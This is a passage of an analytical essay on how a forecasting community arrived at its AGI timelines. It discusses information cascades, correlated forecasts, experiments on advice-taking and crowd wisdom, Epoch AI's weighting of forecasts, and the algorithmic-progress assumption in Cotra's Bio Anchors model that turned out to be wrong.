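Luis couldn't tell what Keiko's research had found because she could say only "early" or "late". Forum users can give a probability. If Keiko had been able to say "56% early", Luis could have worked out that her research pointed to "late", because otherwise she would have said 83%. According to the 2021 review, this holds generally when people can choose from a continuous range of actions and even a small change in belief changes what they do. Each choice then reveals the evidence behind it, so no cascade forms and later people come very close to the truth.

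A timeline can be any year, and forum users often attach probabilities and write long posts about their reasons, so a strict cascade is unlikely but not impossible. But people round their dates, and Clarke complained that they leave out their reasons. The reviewers show that wrong cascades can still form when people pass on only part of their evidence, or when it takes even a little effort to find out what an earlier person believed.

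People may be more likely to copy each other's career choices than each other's AGI timelines. When someone leaves a job to work on AI safety, their friends see a yes-or-no choice but may never hear how likely that person thought AGI was. Several such moves in a row could persuade the next person to follow, even if everyone who moved had doubts.

Cascades also produce too little confidence to explain Clarke's main worry, which was that people hold their timelines too firmly. People in a cascade who understand their position know that their view rests on very little evidence. Luis is never more than 83% sure, even after a hundred people have said "early", and a single new piece of public evidence for "late" would make his own research matter again.

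If an information cascade had set the community's timelines, the names given most often in Clarke's survey would mainly be those of people who had spoken early, and the people relying on them would have added almost no information of their own. The survey is mild evidence against this, because respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as Yudkowsky, who had been writing about advanced AI for well over a decade when Cotra's report appeared in 2020.

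A later arrival can still start a new cascade if people think she is better informed, and whether they gain from following her depends on how much better informed she is. Suppose the first speaker in the model has research that is right 68% of the time, while everyone else's is right about 67% of the time. Everyone else follows her whatever their own research suggests, so the group is right 68% of the time. If her research were no better than theirs, the group would be right 71% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the group would do better by following her.

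A simpler explanation for the short list of names is that research takes time, and once a decent forecast exists, most people gain little by making another. In the 2021 review's version of the model, if research takes any effort at all, only the first person does any, because nobody after them would learn enough to justify the effort. The result is too extreme to take literally, but it suggests that a community of sensible people can end up depending on a few forecasters without confusion or herd instinct. Someone who overrates their own judgement can therefore be useful to everyone else. If the first ten people in the model stubbornly follow their own research, the eleventh can see ten separate findings instead of one or two.

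### Counting one report ten times

Double counting doesn't need a queue or a choice between two options. It needs only a listener who mistakes repetition for confirmation.

Suppose Farah thinks AGI is equally likely to come before or after 2040. A new report contains evidence that favours "before" by 2 to 1, which should take her to 67%. She hasn't read it, but ten friends have, and each tells her "about 67%". If she thinks each friend relied on separate evidence, she will multiply her odds by 2 ten times and arrive at 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. Her friends told her the truth and her arithmetic is correct, but she has counted one report as ten sources.

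Averaging is safer, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Farah hears "2040" from ten people who all read the same report and "2060" from one person who did a separate analysis. The average of the eleven dates is about 2042. If she gave the two sources equal weight, she would get 2050. The separate analysis has almost no effect on her average because fewer people repeat its date.

Economists call this error "correlation neglect". The 2021 review cites experimental evidence that people make it, and describes a model by the economist J. Aislinn Bohren that shows how severe it must be to do lasting damage. In Bohren's model, some people copy their predecessors and others rely only on their own evidence, and nobody can tell which are which. If people estimate the amount of copying roughly correctly, the group eventually reaches the truth. If they badly underestimate it, they treat a growing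 majority as growing evidence, and may become certain of something false. If they badly overestimate it, they never settle on anything.

That is close to the overconfidence Clarke feared, and a forum meets the conditions for it more easily than the conditions for a cascade. Detailed public forecasts help prevent cascades but not double counting, and a precise median or a memorable chart may even be easier to repeat than a vague hunch. Bohren's result also implies that listeners need only a roughly accurate idea of how often the people around them are repeating something, not the origin of every number.

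Survey respondents often named the same few people, which shows how much repetition there could be. When dozens of people rely on Cotra without saying so, each can sound like a separate source. But a respondent who wrote "Cotra" on the form knew where their number came from, and if they told a listener, the listener could count her once. The survey measured how much people relied on her, but double counting also depends on what they told others and what those others assumed. People who absorbed her date from those around them, as the LessWrong respondent did, are a bigger risk because they may not be able to name a source.

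### What 91 correlated forecasts are worth

Forecasters who have never spoken to each other may still share a mistaken assumption, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove errors that run in the same direction. Someone who avoids counting the same evidence twice can therefore still overestimate how reliable the group is.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have the same correlation, *r*. An *r* of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and an *r* of 1 means that everyone makes exactly the same error. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

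n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With 91 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 91 divided by 28, or 3.25. Ninety-one forecasts would carry about as much information as three independent ones.

The 0.3 is illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation between forum users' errors, and it can't be measured directly for a single event that hasn't happened yet. These examples show that the answer depends heavily on that correlation.

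| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 91 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With any positive correlation *r*, the effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 adds less than one independent forecast. If a typical forecaster's date is off by 20 years, the average of 91 forecasts would typically be off by about two years if they were independent and about eleven if their correlation were 0.3.

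The formula depends on how correlated people's errors are, which agreement alone doesn't show. If 91 people say 2040 and AGI arrives in 2040, they agreed because they were right. "Three independent forecasts" means three forecasts as good as a typical member's, and a forecast from one specialist who has spent a year on the question might be worth more than all three.

Relying on the same forecaster can correlate people's errors. Suppose 30 of 91 people adopt Cotra's date exactly, and the other 61 make independent forecasts that are each as accurate as hers. The average of all 91 is then about as accurate as the average of nine independent forecasts. If 45 people adopt her date, that number falls to four. We can't tell from the survey which case is closer to the truth, because it didn't collect dates.

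The consensus may also rest on fewer independent forecasts than there are names, because Kokotajlo's forecast may share Cotra's model and any mistakes in it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, two users who disagreed about the merits of Bio Anchors, Cotra's model, agreed that it greatly overestimated how much computation AI would need. Even the forecast of a respondent who wrote "inside view" might include that mistake.

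### Experiments on crowds that talk

Experimenters have tested whether social influence affects crowds in the ways the mathematics says it could, though with questions much easier than the question of when AGI will arrive.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had recorded in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing about others' answers for the remaining two.

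When students could see other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate, apart from a slight improvement that may have been a result of the study's design. Most students had guessed too low, while a few extremely high guesses pushed the averages far too high. For the murder question, the true figure was 198 and the average first guess was 838. Seeing an inflated average tended to pull the low guesses up towards the truth.

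As the answers converged, the correct answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Yet the students' confidence rose more than when they answered alone.

This looks a lot like Clarke's first two harms, but the experimenters' mathematics suggests that the extra confidence was partly justified. In their identity, the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their answers. If the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average.

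Suppose four friends expect AGI in 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2070, and it arrives in 2044. Their average is 2050, six years too late, and their individual guesses are off by 15 years on average. Each friend then moves halfway to the group's average, and later does so again, which leaves their guesses at 2045, 2047.5, 2052.5 and 2055. The group's average is still six years too late, but the individual guesses are now off by only six years on average. Each friend might reasonably feel better informed. But an outsider who asked all four would hear no date earlier than 2045, and might rule out 2044.

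So convergence can help a community's members while misleading anyone who treats them as independent experts. A grantmaker who polls 20 AI safety researchers and is impressed by how closely they agree could be misled in this way.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can also make a group's average more accurate, depending on who sees whose answers. They recruited people online and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In 13 groups of 40, everyone saw the average answer of four other members. In another 13, one randomly chosen person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Another eight groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing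 anyone else's.

The experimenters measured errors in standard deviations of people's first answers, so that they could compare questions on different scales.

| Group | Error of the group's average before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyone sees four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, on the helpful side | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, on the unhelpful side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

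Twelve of the 13 evenly connected groups improved. The experimenters explain that people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more than others did, even when both had seen answers equally far from their own, so the average moved towards the answers of people who knew more. Forum discussion could work in the same way if people with good evidence about AI are also the hardest to talk out of their views. But people can be stubborn without having good evidence, and calorie estimates, unlike AI timelines, don't divide people into factions.

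When one person was at the centre, the group moved towards the truth if that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, even if it was less accurate than the average. Otherwise, the group moved away from the truth. Centola told Penn Engineering that opinion leaders were more likely to mislead a group than to improve it, but the study's appendix doesn't really support that, since the central person was on the helpful side for 30 of the 57 estimates. Central people did mislead groups, but about half the time, as you might expect when the leader is chosen at random.

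The forum users who named Cotra chose someone who had spent far longer on the question than most of them. The experimenters couldn't test a leader like that, because in their study a person who did well on one question was hardly any more likely to do well on the next. The forum also had no single centre and probably lay somewhere between the two kinds of network, with Cotra better connected than anyone else.

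A concentrated network can sometimes make a group's estimates more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. In those experiments, centralised influence tended to help when people's first answers had a long tail of very high guesses, and to hurt when the answers were spread more evenly. A few absurd guesses can distort an average, and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them. AI forecasts could easily have such a tail, if most people name a year this century and a few name one several centuries away. In that case, gathering around one sensible forecaster might bring the community's average closer to the truth, though so would taking the median.

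## The case that members judged for themselves or deferred with good reason

The same evidence can also be read as showing that some people in effective altruism worked out their own AI timelines before the best-known forecast existed, and that many of the rest were right to rely on someone who knew more. Only one small exercise directly supports the first claim. Arithmetic and many experiments support the second, though none of the experiments were about AI.

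### Eight curves drawn at Oxford in 2017

In 2017, Toby Ord ran an exercise with colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Each person drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was to arrive by each year. Nobody saw anyone else's curve during the exercise. Ord posted the medians in December 2025, after Yudkowsky accused Oxford effective altruists, among others, of having bad timelines (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, 2025). The eight medians, including Ord's own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

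Cotra's report came out three years later, so none of the eight could have taken a date from it. Their middle estimate of 2034 was about 16 years earlier than her first median. Leaving out any one of the eight doesn't change that estimate. Their medians span 55 years, which would be odd if everyone had adopted the same forecast.

Five of them, though, fall between 2032 and 2035. Hiding the curves stopped people from copying each other in the room, but they were colleagues who could have been discussing the subject for months. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, recalled in the same thread a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. A couple of leading AI safety researchers had started arguing for five-year timelines, and DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people. MacAskill remembered many others having timelines of 10 to 20 years,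 which in 2017 meant 2027 to 2037, a range that includes all five clustered medians. The eight people might have reached their medians by thinking separately about the same news or by picking up dates they had heard from others.

It is too early to say whether the medians have "held up well", as Ord thinks they have. Another commenter, titotal, objected to Yudkowsky that nobody can call a timeline bad before the event has happened, and the same reasoning applies to calling one good. The earliest median date has already passed. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord's 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred, though it was for transformative AI rather than AGI. The 2017 medians look sensible beside many current forecasts, but that only compares old opinions with newer ones, some of them held by the same people.

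The exercise also covered only eight researchers at one institute, the kind of people others deferred to, so it shows little about ordinary forum users. It is decent evidence that some specialists had their own timelines before 2020, but almost no evidence of how many members did.

Those specialists' views also could not help people who never heard them. Ord posted the medians eight years after the exercise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. If that memory is right, a forum user looking for someone to rely on in 2022 could choose from a narrower range of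 opinion than the community held.

### When copying beats compromise

People who defer to a reliable source can all be right with almost no independent thought. If 91 people looked up the date of the next total solar eclipse, they would all answer 2 August 2027. People can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. Ten engineers who study the same chart of chip prices may make similar forecasts without copying each other or making a mistake.

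Checking everything for oneself also takes time and effort. *Tools for deferring gracefully* argues that truly doubting something important is often very hard work, so it is reasonable not to do it all the time. A malaria researcher who spends six months building an AI forecast gives up six months of malaria research, and may end up with a less accurate date than they could have taken from someone else.

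How much worse depends on how good each forecaster is. Suppose Sana, a newcomer, expects AGI in 2060 and a specialist expects it in 2040. The specialist's forecasts are typically off by 5 years and Sana's by 15. Neither of them tends to be too early or too late, and their errors are independent. If Sana gives the specialist's date a weight of *w* and her own a weight of 1 − *w*, her expected squared error is

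25*w*² + 225(1 − *w*)²

This is smallest when *w* is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.9. Sana should say 2042.

| Weight on the specialist | Sana's date | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2060 | 15.0 |
| 0.3 | 2054 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 2050 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 2042 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2040 | 5.0 |

Giving her own date and the specialist's equal weight leaves Sana with a larger error than copying the specialist's date would, though it feels fair. Even with the best weights, including her own analysis reduces the error by only about three months compared with copying.

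If their errors are correlated, she may not gain even that. At a correlation of one third, the best weight on the specialist's date is exactly 1. Sana shares some of the specialist's errors and adds larger ones of her own, so including her date in the average wouldn't improve it. Correlated errors are a reason to distrust a crowd, but they can also be a reason for a novice to adopt a specialist's date instead of averaging it with her own.

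### A specialist nobody can test

Sana needed to know that the specialist's typical error was 5 years. She could estimate the typical error of a weather forecaster, who makes hundreds of forecasts a year and soon finds out which were wrong. But AGI will arrive at most once, so she could not estimate the specialist's error the same way. The specialist may have a good record on smaller questions, such as how AI will score on a test next year, but skill at answering those might not extend to predicting a date decades away.

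Suppose the specialist's typical error is really 30 years. The best weight is then 0.2, and if Sana sticks to 0.9, she will typically be off by 27 years, almost twice as far as if she had ignored the specialist. Even if she gives the 30-year error only a 10% chance, and the original 5 years a 90% chance, the best weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.67. If she thinks the two are equally likely, it falls to 0.33, and her date moves from 2042 to 2053.

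The case for deferring therefore weakens quickly if the specialist might be badly wrong. But Sana can't test her own accuracy either. If she thinks her own typical error is as likely to be 60 years as 15, and the specialist's is as likely to be 30 as 5, the best weight on the specialist goes back up to 0.8. Doubting experts is a reason to trust oneself more only if one doubts oneself less, and a newcomer to AI forecasting should probably doubt their own judgment more than an expert's.

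When people can't check whether advisers were right, they might instead trust those who agree with them. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation (2021)* reports that when people's judgments and errors are correlated, the trust they develop without feedback differs in predictable ways from the trust they develop with it. Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy in that situation, because an adviser who shares your mistakes will agree with you about them. For example, two readers of the same flawed report could each come to overrate the other's judgment.

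In his Forethought essay, Ord responds to the same problem by relying on many experts and keeping their disagreement. He argues that a narrow forecast gives too little weight to the possibility that some equally informed person sees things more clearly. He suggests one could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. If one expert gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and another gives 20%, someone who can't tell which forecast is better can average them to get 50%. That person is still deferring to experts, but the forecast doesn't depend on picking the right one.

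### Do people take too much advice or too little?

Most people in experiments give advice too little weight, so if members deferred too readily, they were doing the opposite. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran four studies, three measuring how much weight people gave to someone else's estimate and one measuring what they would pay for it. People gave better advisers more weight, but too little to good and poor advisers alike. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

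Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, describes a typical design. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events from the previous 300 years. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and one from another student, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer more accurate than average. The weight students gave the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it, averaged 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5.

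In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869. Giving the adviser a weight of 0.27 produces 1885, while weighting the two guesses equally produces 1867 or 1868. Two guesses won't usually fall so evenly on either side of the truth, but when they fall on opposite sides, averaging cancels some of the error. The real students' answers improved when they used advice, though by less than they could have.

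The same pattern holds in a much larger body of work. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. Moving halfway is about right if the adviser is independent and as accurate as oneself. It is much too little for a real expert, as Sana's case shows, and 32% may be too much for a bad adviser.

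This caution might be excusable, because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested whether lack of information was the problem. Across two experiments, 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen and stated how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence before giving a final answer. Each person worked with seven advisers in turn, some more accurate than they were and some less. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how well they and each adviser had performed so far. Participants still gave too much weight to their own judgments, and they underused good advice most when the adviser was more accurate than they were.

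### From the laboratory to the forum

Forum users may have the same habit. Bailey and colleagues found no evidence that age, gender or living in an individualist culture changed how much advice people took. In Yaniv's experiments, the more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight. Many forum users also admire inside views, which gives them an extra reason to keep their own.

But the students had to write down their own date before they saw anyone else's. Many people who join effective altruism hear "2040" before they have thought about when AGI will come. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) studied people in a similar position, using questions such as how many calories an orange contains. They found that people who hadn't formed an opinion beforehand took other people's opinions into account in a largely unbiased way, according to a summary by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) in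 *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. This result is the biggest obstacle to applying the usual finding to newcomers, who may not have formed an opinion either.

People can also come to think of a borrowed date as their own. In their first experiment, Trouche and colleagues asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then let them revise their answers after seeing what they believed were other participants' estimates. On one question, the researchers presented an arbitrary number as the person's own earlier answer and the person's real answer as someone else's. About three-quarters of the participants didn't notice, and they favoured the number they thought was theirs. Similarly, someone who picked up Cotra's date years ago and forgot its source might defend it against new advice as stubbornly as if they had calculated it.

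People who trust an adviser are also more likely to follow the advice without examining it carefully, according to *Trust is a two way street (2025)*. Trouche and colleagues cite evidence that signs of expertise and a chance to exchange arguments both make people less resistant to advice, and their own experiments suggest that people give more weight to repeated opinions. On the forum, members find detailed arguments and apparent experts, and they see the same few dates many times.

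One laboratory result is more reassuring about double counting. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe earlier work in which people gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight of them. Someone who does this won't become nearly certain because ten friends repeat one report, but will give too little weight to ten friends who have each done separate research.

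The averages also don't show how individuals behave. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people often keep their original estimate, sometimes move partway toward the advice, and sometimes adopt it completely. An average weight of 0.3 could therefore mean that three people in ten copied the adviser and the other seven ignored the advice. If 91 forum users treated Cotra's date that way, about 27 would hold exactly her date. A community can therefore give advice too little weight on average and still have strongly correlated errors.

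### Deferring for a purpose

People sometimes go along with a date without believing it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about deference on the forum, separates deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring to authority so that a group can work together. Suppose the director of a charity tells staff to plan for AGI in 2035. An employee who expects 2050 can reasonably build the training programme around 2035, since the charity would achieve little if every department used its own date. But it would be misleading for her to tell a friend that she "thinks" AGI will arrive in 2035, because the director's planning assumption would then look like another forecast.

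Cotton-Barratt also warns about deferring to someone when too little information passes between the two people. A reader who can ask Cotra what she meant is in a better position than one who remembers "2040" from an article and applies it to a kind of AI she wasn't forecasting. Similarly, a community is safer relying openly on one report than on long chains of acquaintances.

### Deference done in the open

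In January 2023, two months before Clarke published the survey results, Epoch AI published an unusually clear example of open deference. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) collected five forecasts from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment. Eight Epoch staff members then gave each forecast a weight. They weighted models by how likely they thought the assumptions and method were to be basically right, and judgments by how likely they thought the forecasters were to be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

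| Forecast | Basis | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Bio Anchors | Computation needed, judged by comparison with biology | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | How long AI research has gone on without success | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps to faster economic growth | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | The rate of major discoveries in AI | After 3000 | 0.03 |
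| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety | Eight forecasters with strong records | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 314 users of the site | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra | Her personal forecast from 2022 | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | His reading of several models and arguments | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 738 responses in 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 |

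The combined models had a median of 2089, and the combined judgments had a median of 2045. Epoch AI warned readers not to take either median too literally. The forecasts didn't all predict the same thing, and the results, especially from the models, depended heavily on the weights and the method of averaging. The staff wouldn't necessarily have used the same weights for their own timelines.

Epoch published each person's weights, so anyone can see how much they disagreed. One staff member gave Bio Anchors 0.83 of the weight among the models, and another gave it 0.14. Applied to the published probabilities, the first person's weights imply about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second person's about 16%. Both deferred to the same five models but differed in which ones they trusted, and a reader can argue with that choice.

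The sources were open about their reasoning, but not all were independent. Two came from Cotra, who derived her personal forecast from the Bio Anchors model, and Epoch noticed that staff who trusted the model tended to trust her forecast too. Epoch also favoured sources who had written down their reasoning in detail. It left out Kokotajlo's forecast, which put AGI much earlier, because he had explained it less fully. Staff trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus partly because they were already familiar with their work, which is a reasonable basis for trust but doesn't show that either can forecast AGI.

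The 44-year gap between the two medians could support either side. Epoch took it as a sign that the forecasters were using information or reasoning that none of the models contained, such as recent progress in machine learning. That would be independent judgment. But forecasters who had picked up early dates from each other would also differ from the models.

The published weights allow a rough test of how much the forecasts depended on Cotra. If we drop Bio Anchors and rescale the other models' weights, the model-based chance of transformative AI by 2050 falls from Epoch's 27% to about 11%. If we drop her personal forecast from the judgments, the judgment-based chance stays at about 57%. But the members of Samotsvety and the users of Metaculus could all have read her report before making their own forecasts, and reweighting can't remove any influence it had on them.

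## The case that one funder's forecast set the consensus

Cotra was working for Open Philanthropy when she wrote the forecast that Clarke's respondents relied on most. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the funder had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, and expected her report to affect millions of dollars in grants. Anyone hoping for a grant or a job in AI safety had a reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought. The community may therefore have taken its timelines largely from one organisation, because of its money, its reputation or both.

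This matters more because one of the forecast's main assumptions turned out to be badly wrong. Anyone who used the model without changing that assumption got a later date than the evidence now supports.

### How Bio Anchors works

Researchers measure the work of training an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Cotra wanted to know how many it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford that many. She worked it out in four steps:

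1. Estimate how much computation the training would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year, because better algorithms get the same result with less computation.
3. Estimate how much computation the biggest developer could buy each year, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, until the size of the world economy limits them.
4. Find the year in which the developer can afford as much as the training needs.

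The amount needed in 2020 was very uncertain, so Cotra gave it a wide probability distribution. The model therefore produces a probability for each year instead of a single date. She built the distribution from six comparisons with biology. The table gives her median for each, as copied by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post.

| Comparison | Basis | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for the need to halve | Room for improvement |
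|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from very short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 times |
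| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 times |

The "horizon" is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, from seconds to years. Training on longer tasks takes more computation because the model has to run for longer to learn each lesson. Cotra gave the six comparisons a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

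If the medium-horizon comparison is right, the training would have needed 300 billion times the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If that requirement halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold by 2040, to 300 million times GPT-3's. A developer would have to get that much computation from cheaper chips and a bigger budget.

Overall, Cotra estimated the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by the end of the century. These are the chances that somebody will be able to afford the training, which she used as a stand-in for arrival. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends her report as a way of setting bounds on timelines rather than pinpointing a date, so people who pass on "2050" as a best guess are using the report for a different purpose.

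They may also be changing what it predicts. As Matthew Barnett pointed out in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, which would more than double the economy within four years. An AI could do most people's jobs well before the economy grew that fast.

### A draft and its revision

Cotra posted the report on LessWrong as a draft in September 2020. In the post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to spread it, for example by posting its key graphs on social media, because it might contain errors and didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". The report was still a draft the following May, when she discussed it in an interview for the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

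Cotra's own forecast was close to the model's, with a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These were roughly her all-things-considered probabilities, because she knew of no other approach that gave her much reason to change them. But she admitted that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day or with a different framing of the question.

In August 2022, two months before Clarke's survey, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 to 35% (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra 2022). She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, become more optimistic about training on short tasks, and noticed that AI was improving surprisingly fast. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations rather than to events. So respondents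 who wrote "Cotra" were relying on a forecast she had just changed, partly because of what other people had told her.

### Kokotajlo's version

Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model and got a much earlier date. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what seemed right to him and getting a median of about 2030. He had explained two of the changes in an older comment, which another user quoted there. He thought the training would need substantially less computation than Cotra estimated, and he worried that the need would fall faster than she projected.

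He also thought her report was the best work on AI timelines, and that everyone should base their forecast on some variation of it. He called it a mistake to treat the model as one of several to average. If Cotra's approach gave 2050 and a projection of economic growth gave 2070, he thought forecasters should work out what the growth data implied for the model's inputs and run it again, rather than settle on 2060. He argued that even someone who thinks AI will run short of data could use the model by changing how quickly the need for computation falls.

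This is reasonable advice for one forecaster, since averaging a good model with a bad one makes the result worse. It is riskier for a community, because if everyone followed it, every forecast would be vulnerable to the same mistake in the model's structure.

One reply asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen inputs to fit it, since the same model could produce 2030 or 2050. He answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. The objection makes him look more independent of Cotra, because her mistakes would have had little effect on his date if he already expected AI around 2030. But if the model did change his mind, any of her mistakes that he left in it could have affected his date too.

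People disagree about how much of Cotra's work survived in Kokotajlo's later forecasts. Kokotajlo sees them as building on hers, but another commenter found that hard to believe. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that his main improvement was to throw out the biological comparisons and use his own estimates of the computation needed. The group he leads still works this way. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates how much computation AI needs to reach a milestone in automated programming, based on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo seems to have kept Cotra's way of turning a gap in computation into a date but replaced her way of measuring the gap.

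People who chose their own inputs may also have influenced each other. Cotra's draft came with a tool that let readers see other people's forecasts for various inputs. Seeing these may have pulled their inputs closer together, as happened with the students' answers in Zurich.

### The assumption that failed

Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, returned to Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had published in 2023. Crox compared the forecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's figures for what had happened since 2020 and what AI companies were planning.

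Effective computation is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7 times a year. They were fairly close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive given how much companies went on to spend. Most of the error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real gain was about 200%.

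Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, it took about 44 times less, so the computation needed had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers had worked directly on image classification but could not work directly on a transformative model, so she used halving times of two to three and a half years. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of frontier AI. A gain of 200% a year halves the computation needed about every seven and a half months.

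The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's, from 2013. Cotra didn't examine it in detail and relied on a summary from "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who thought it implied similar or slightly slower progress. Clarke's respondents often named Christiano as well as Cotra. Someone who averaged their views would probably have counted some of the same evidence twice, at least on this input.

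Cotra acknowledged the weakness, writing that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the estimate rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that progress would be faster, and thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for inputs like this one. A careful reader of the report could have found the problem, but someone who had only heard "2050" would not have known about it.

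### Are people who share a model independent?

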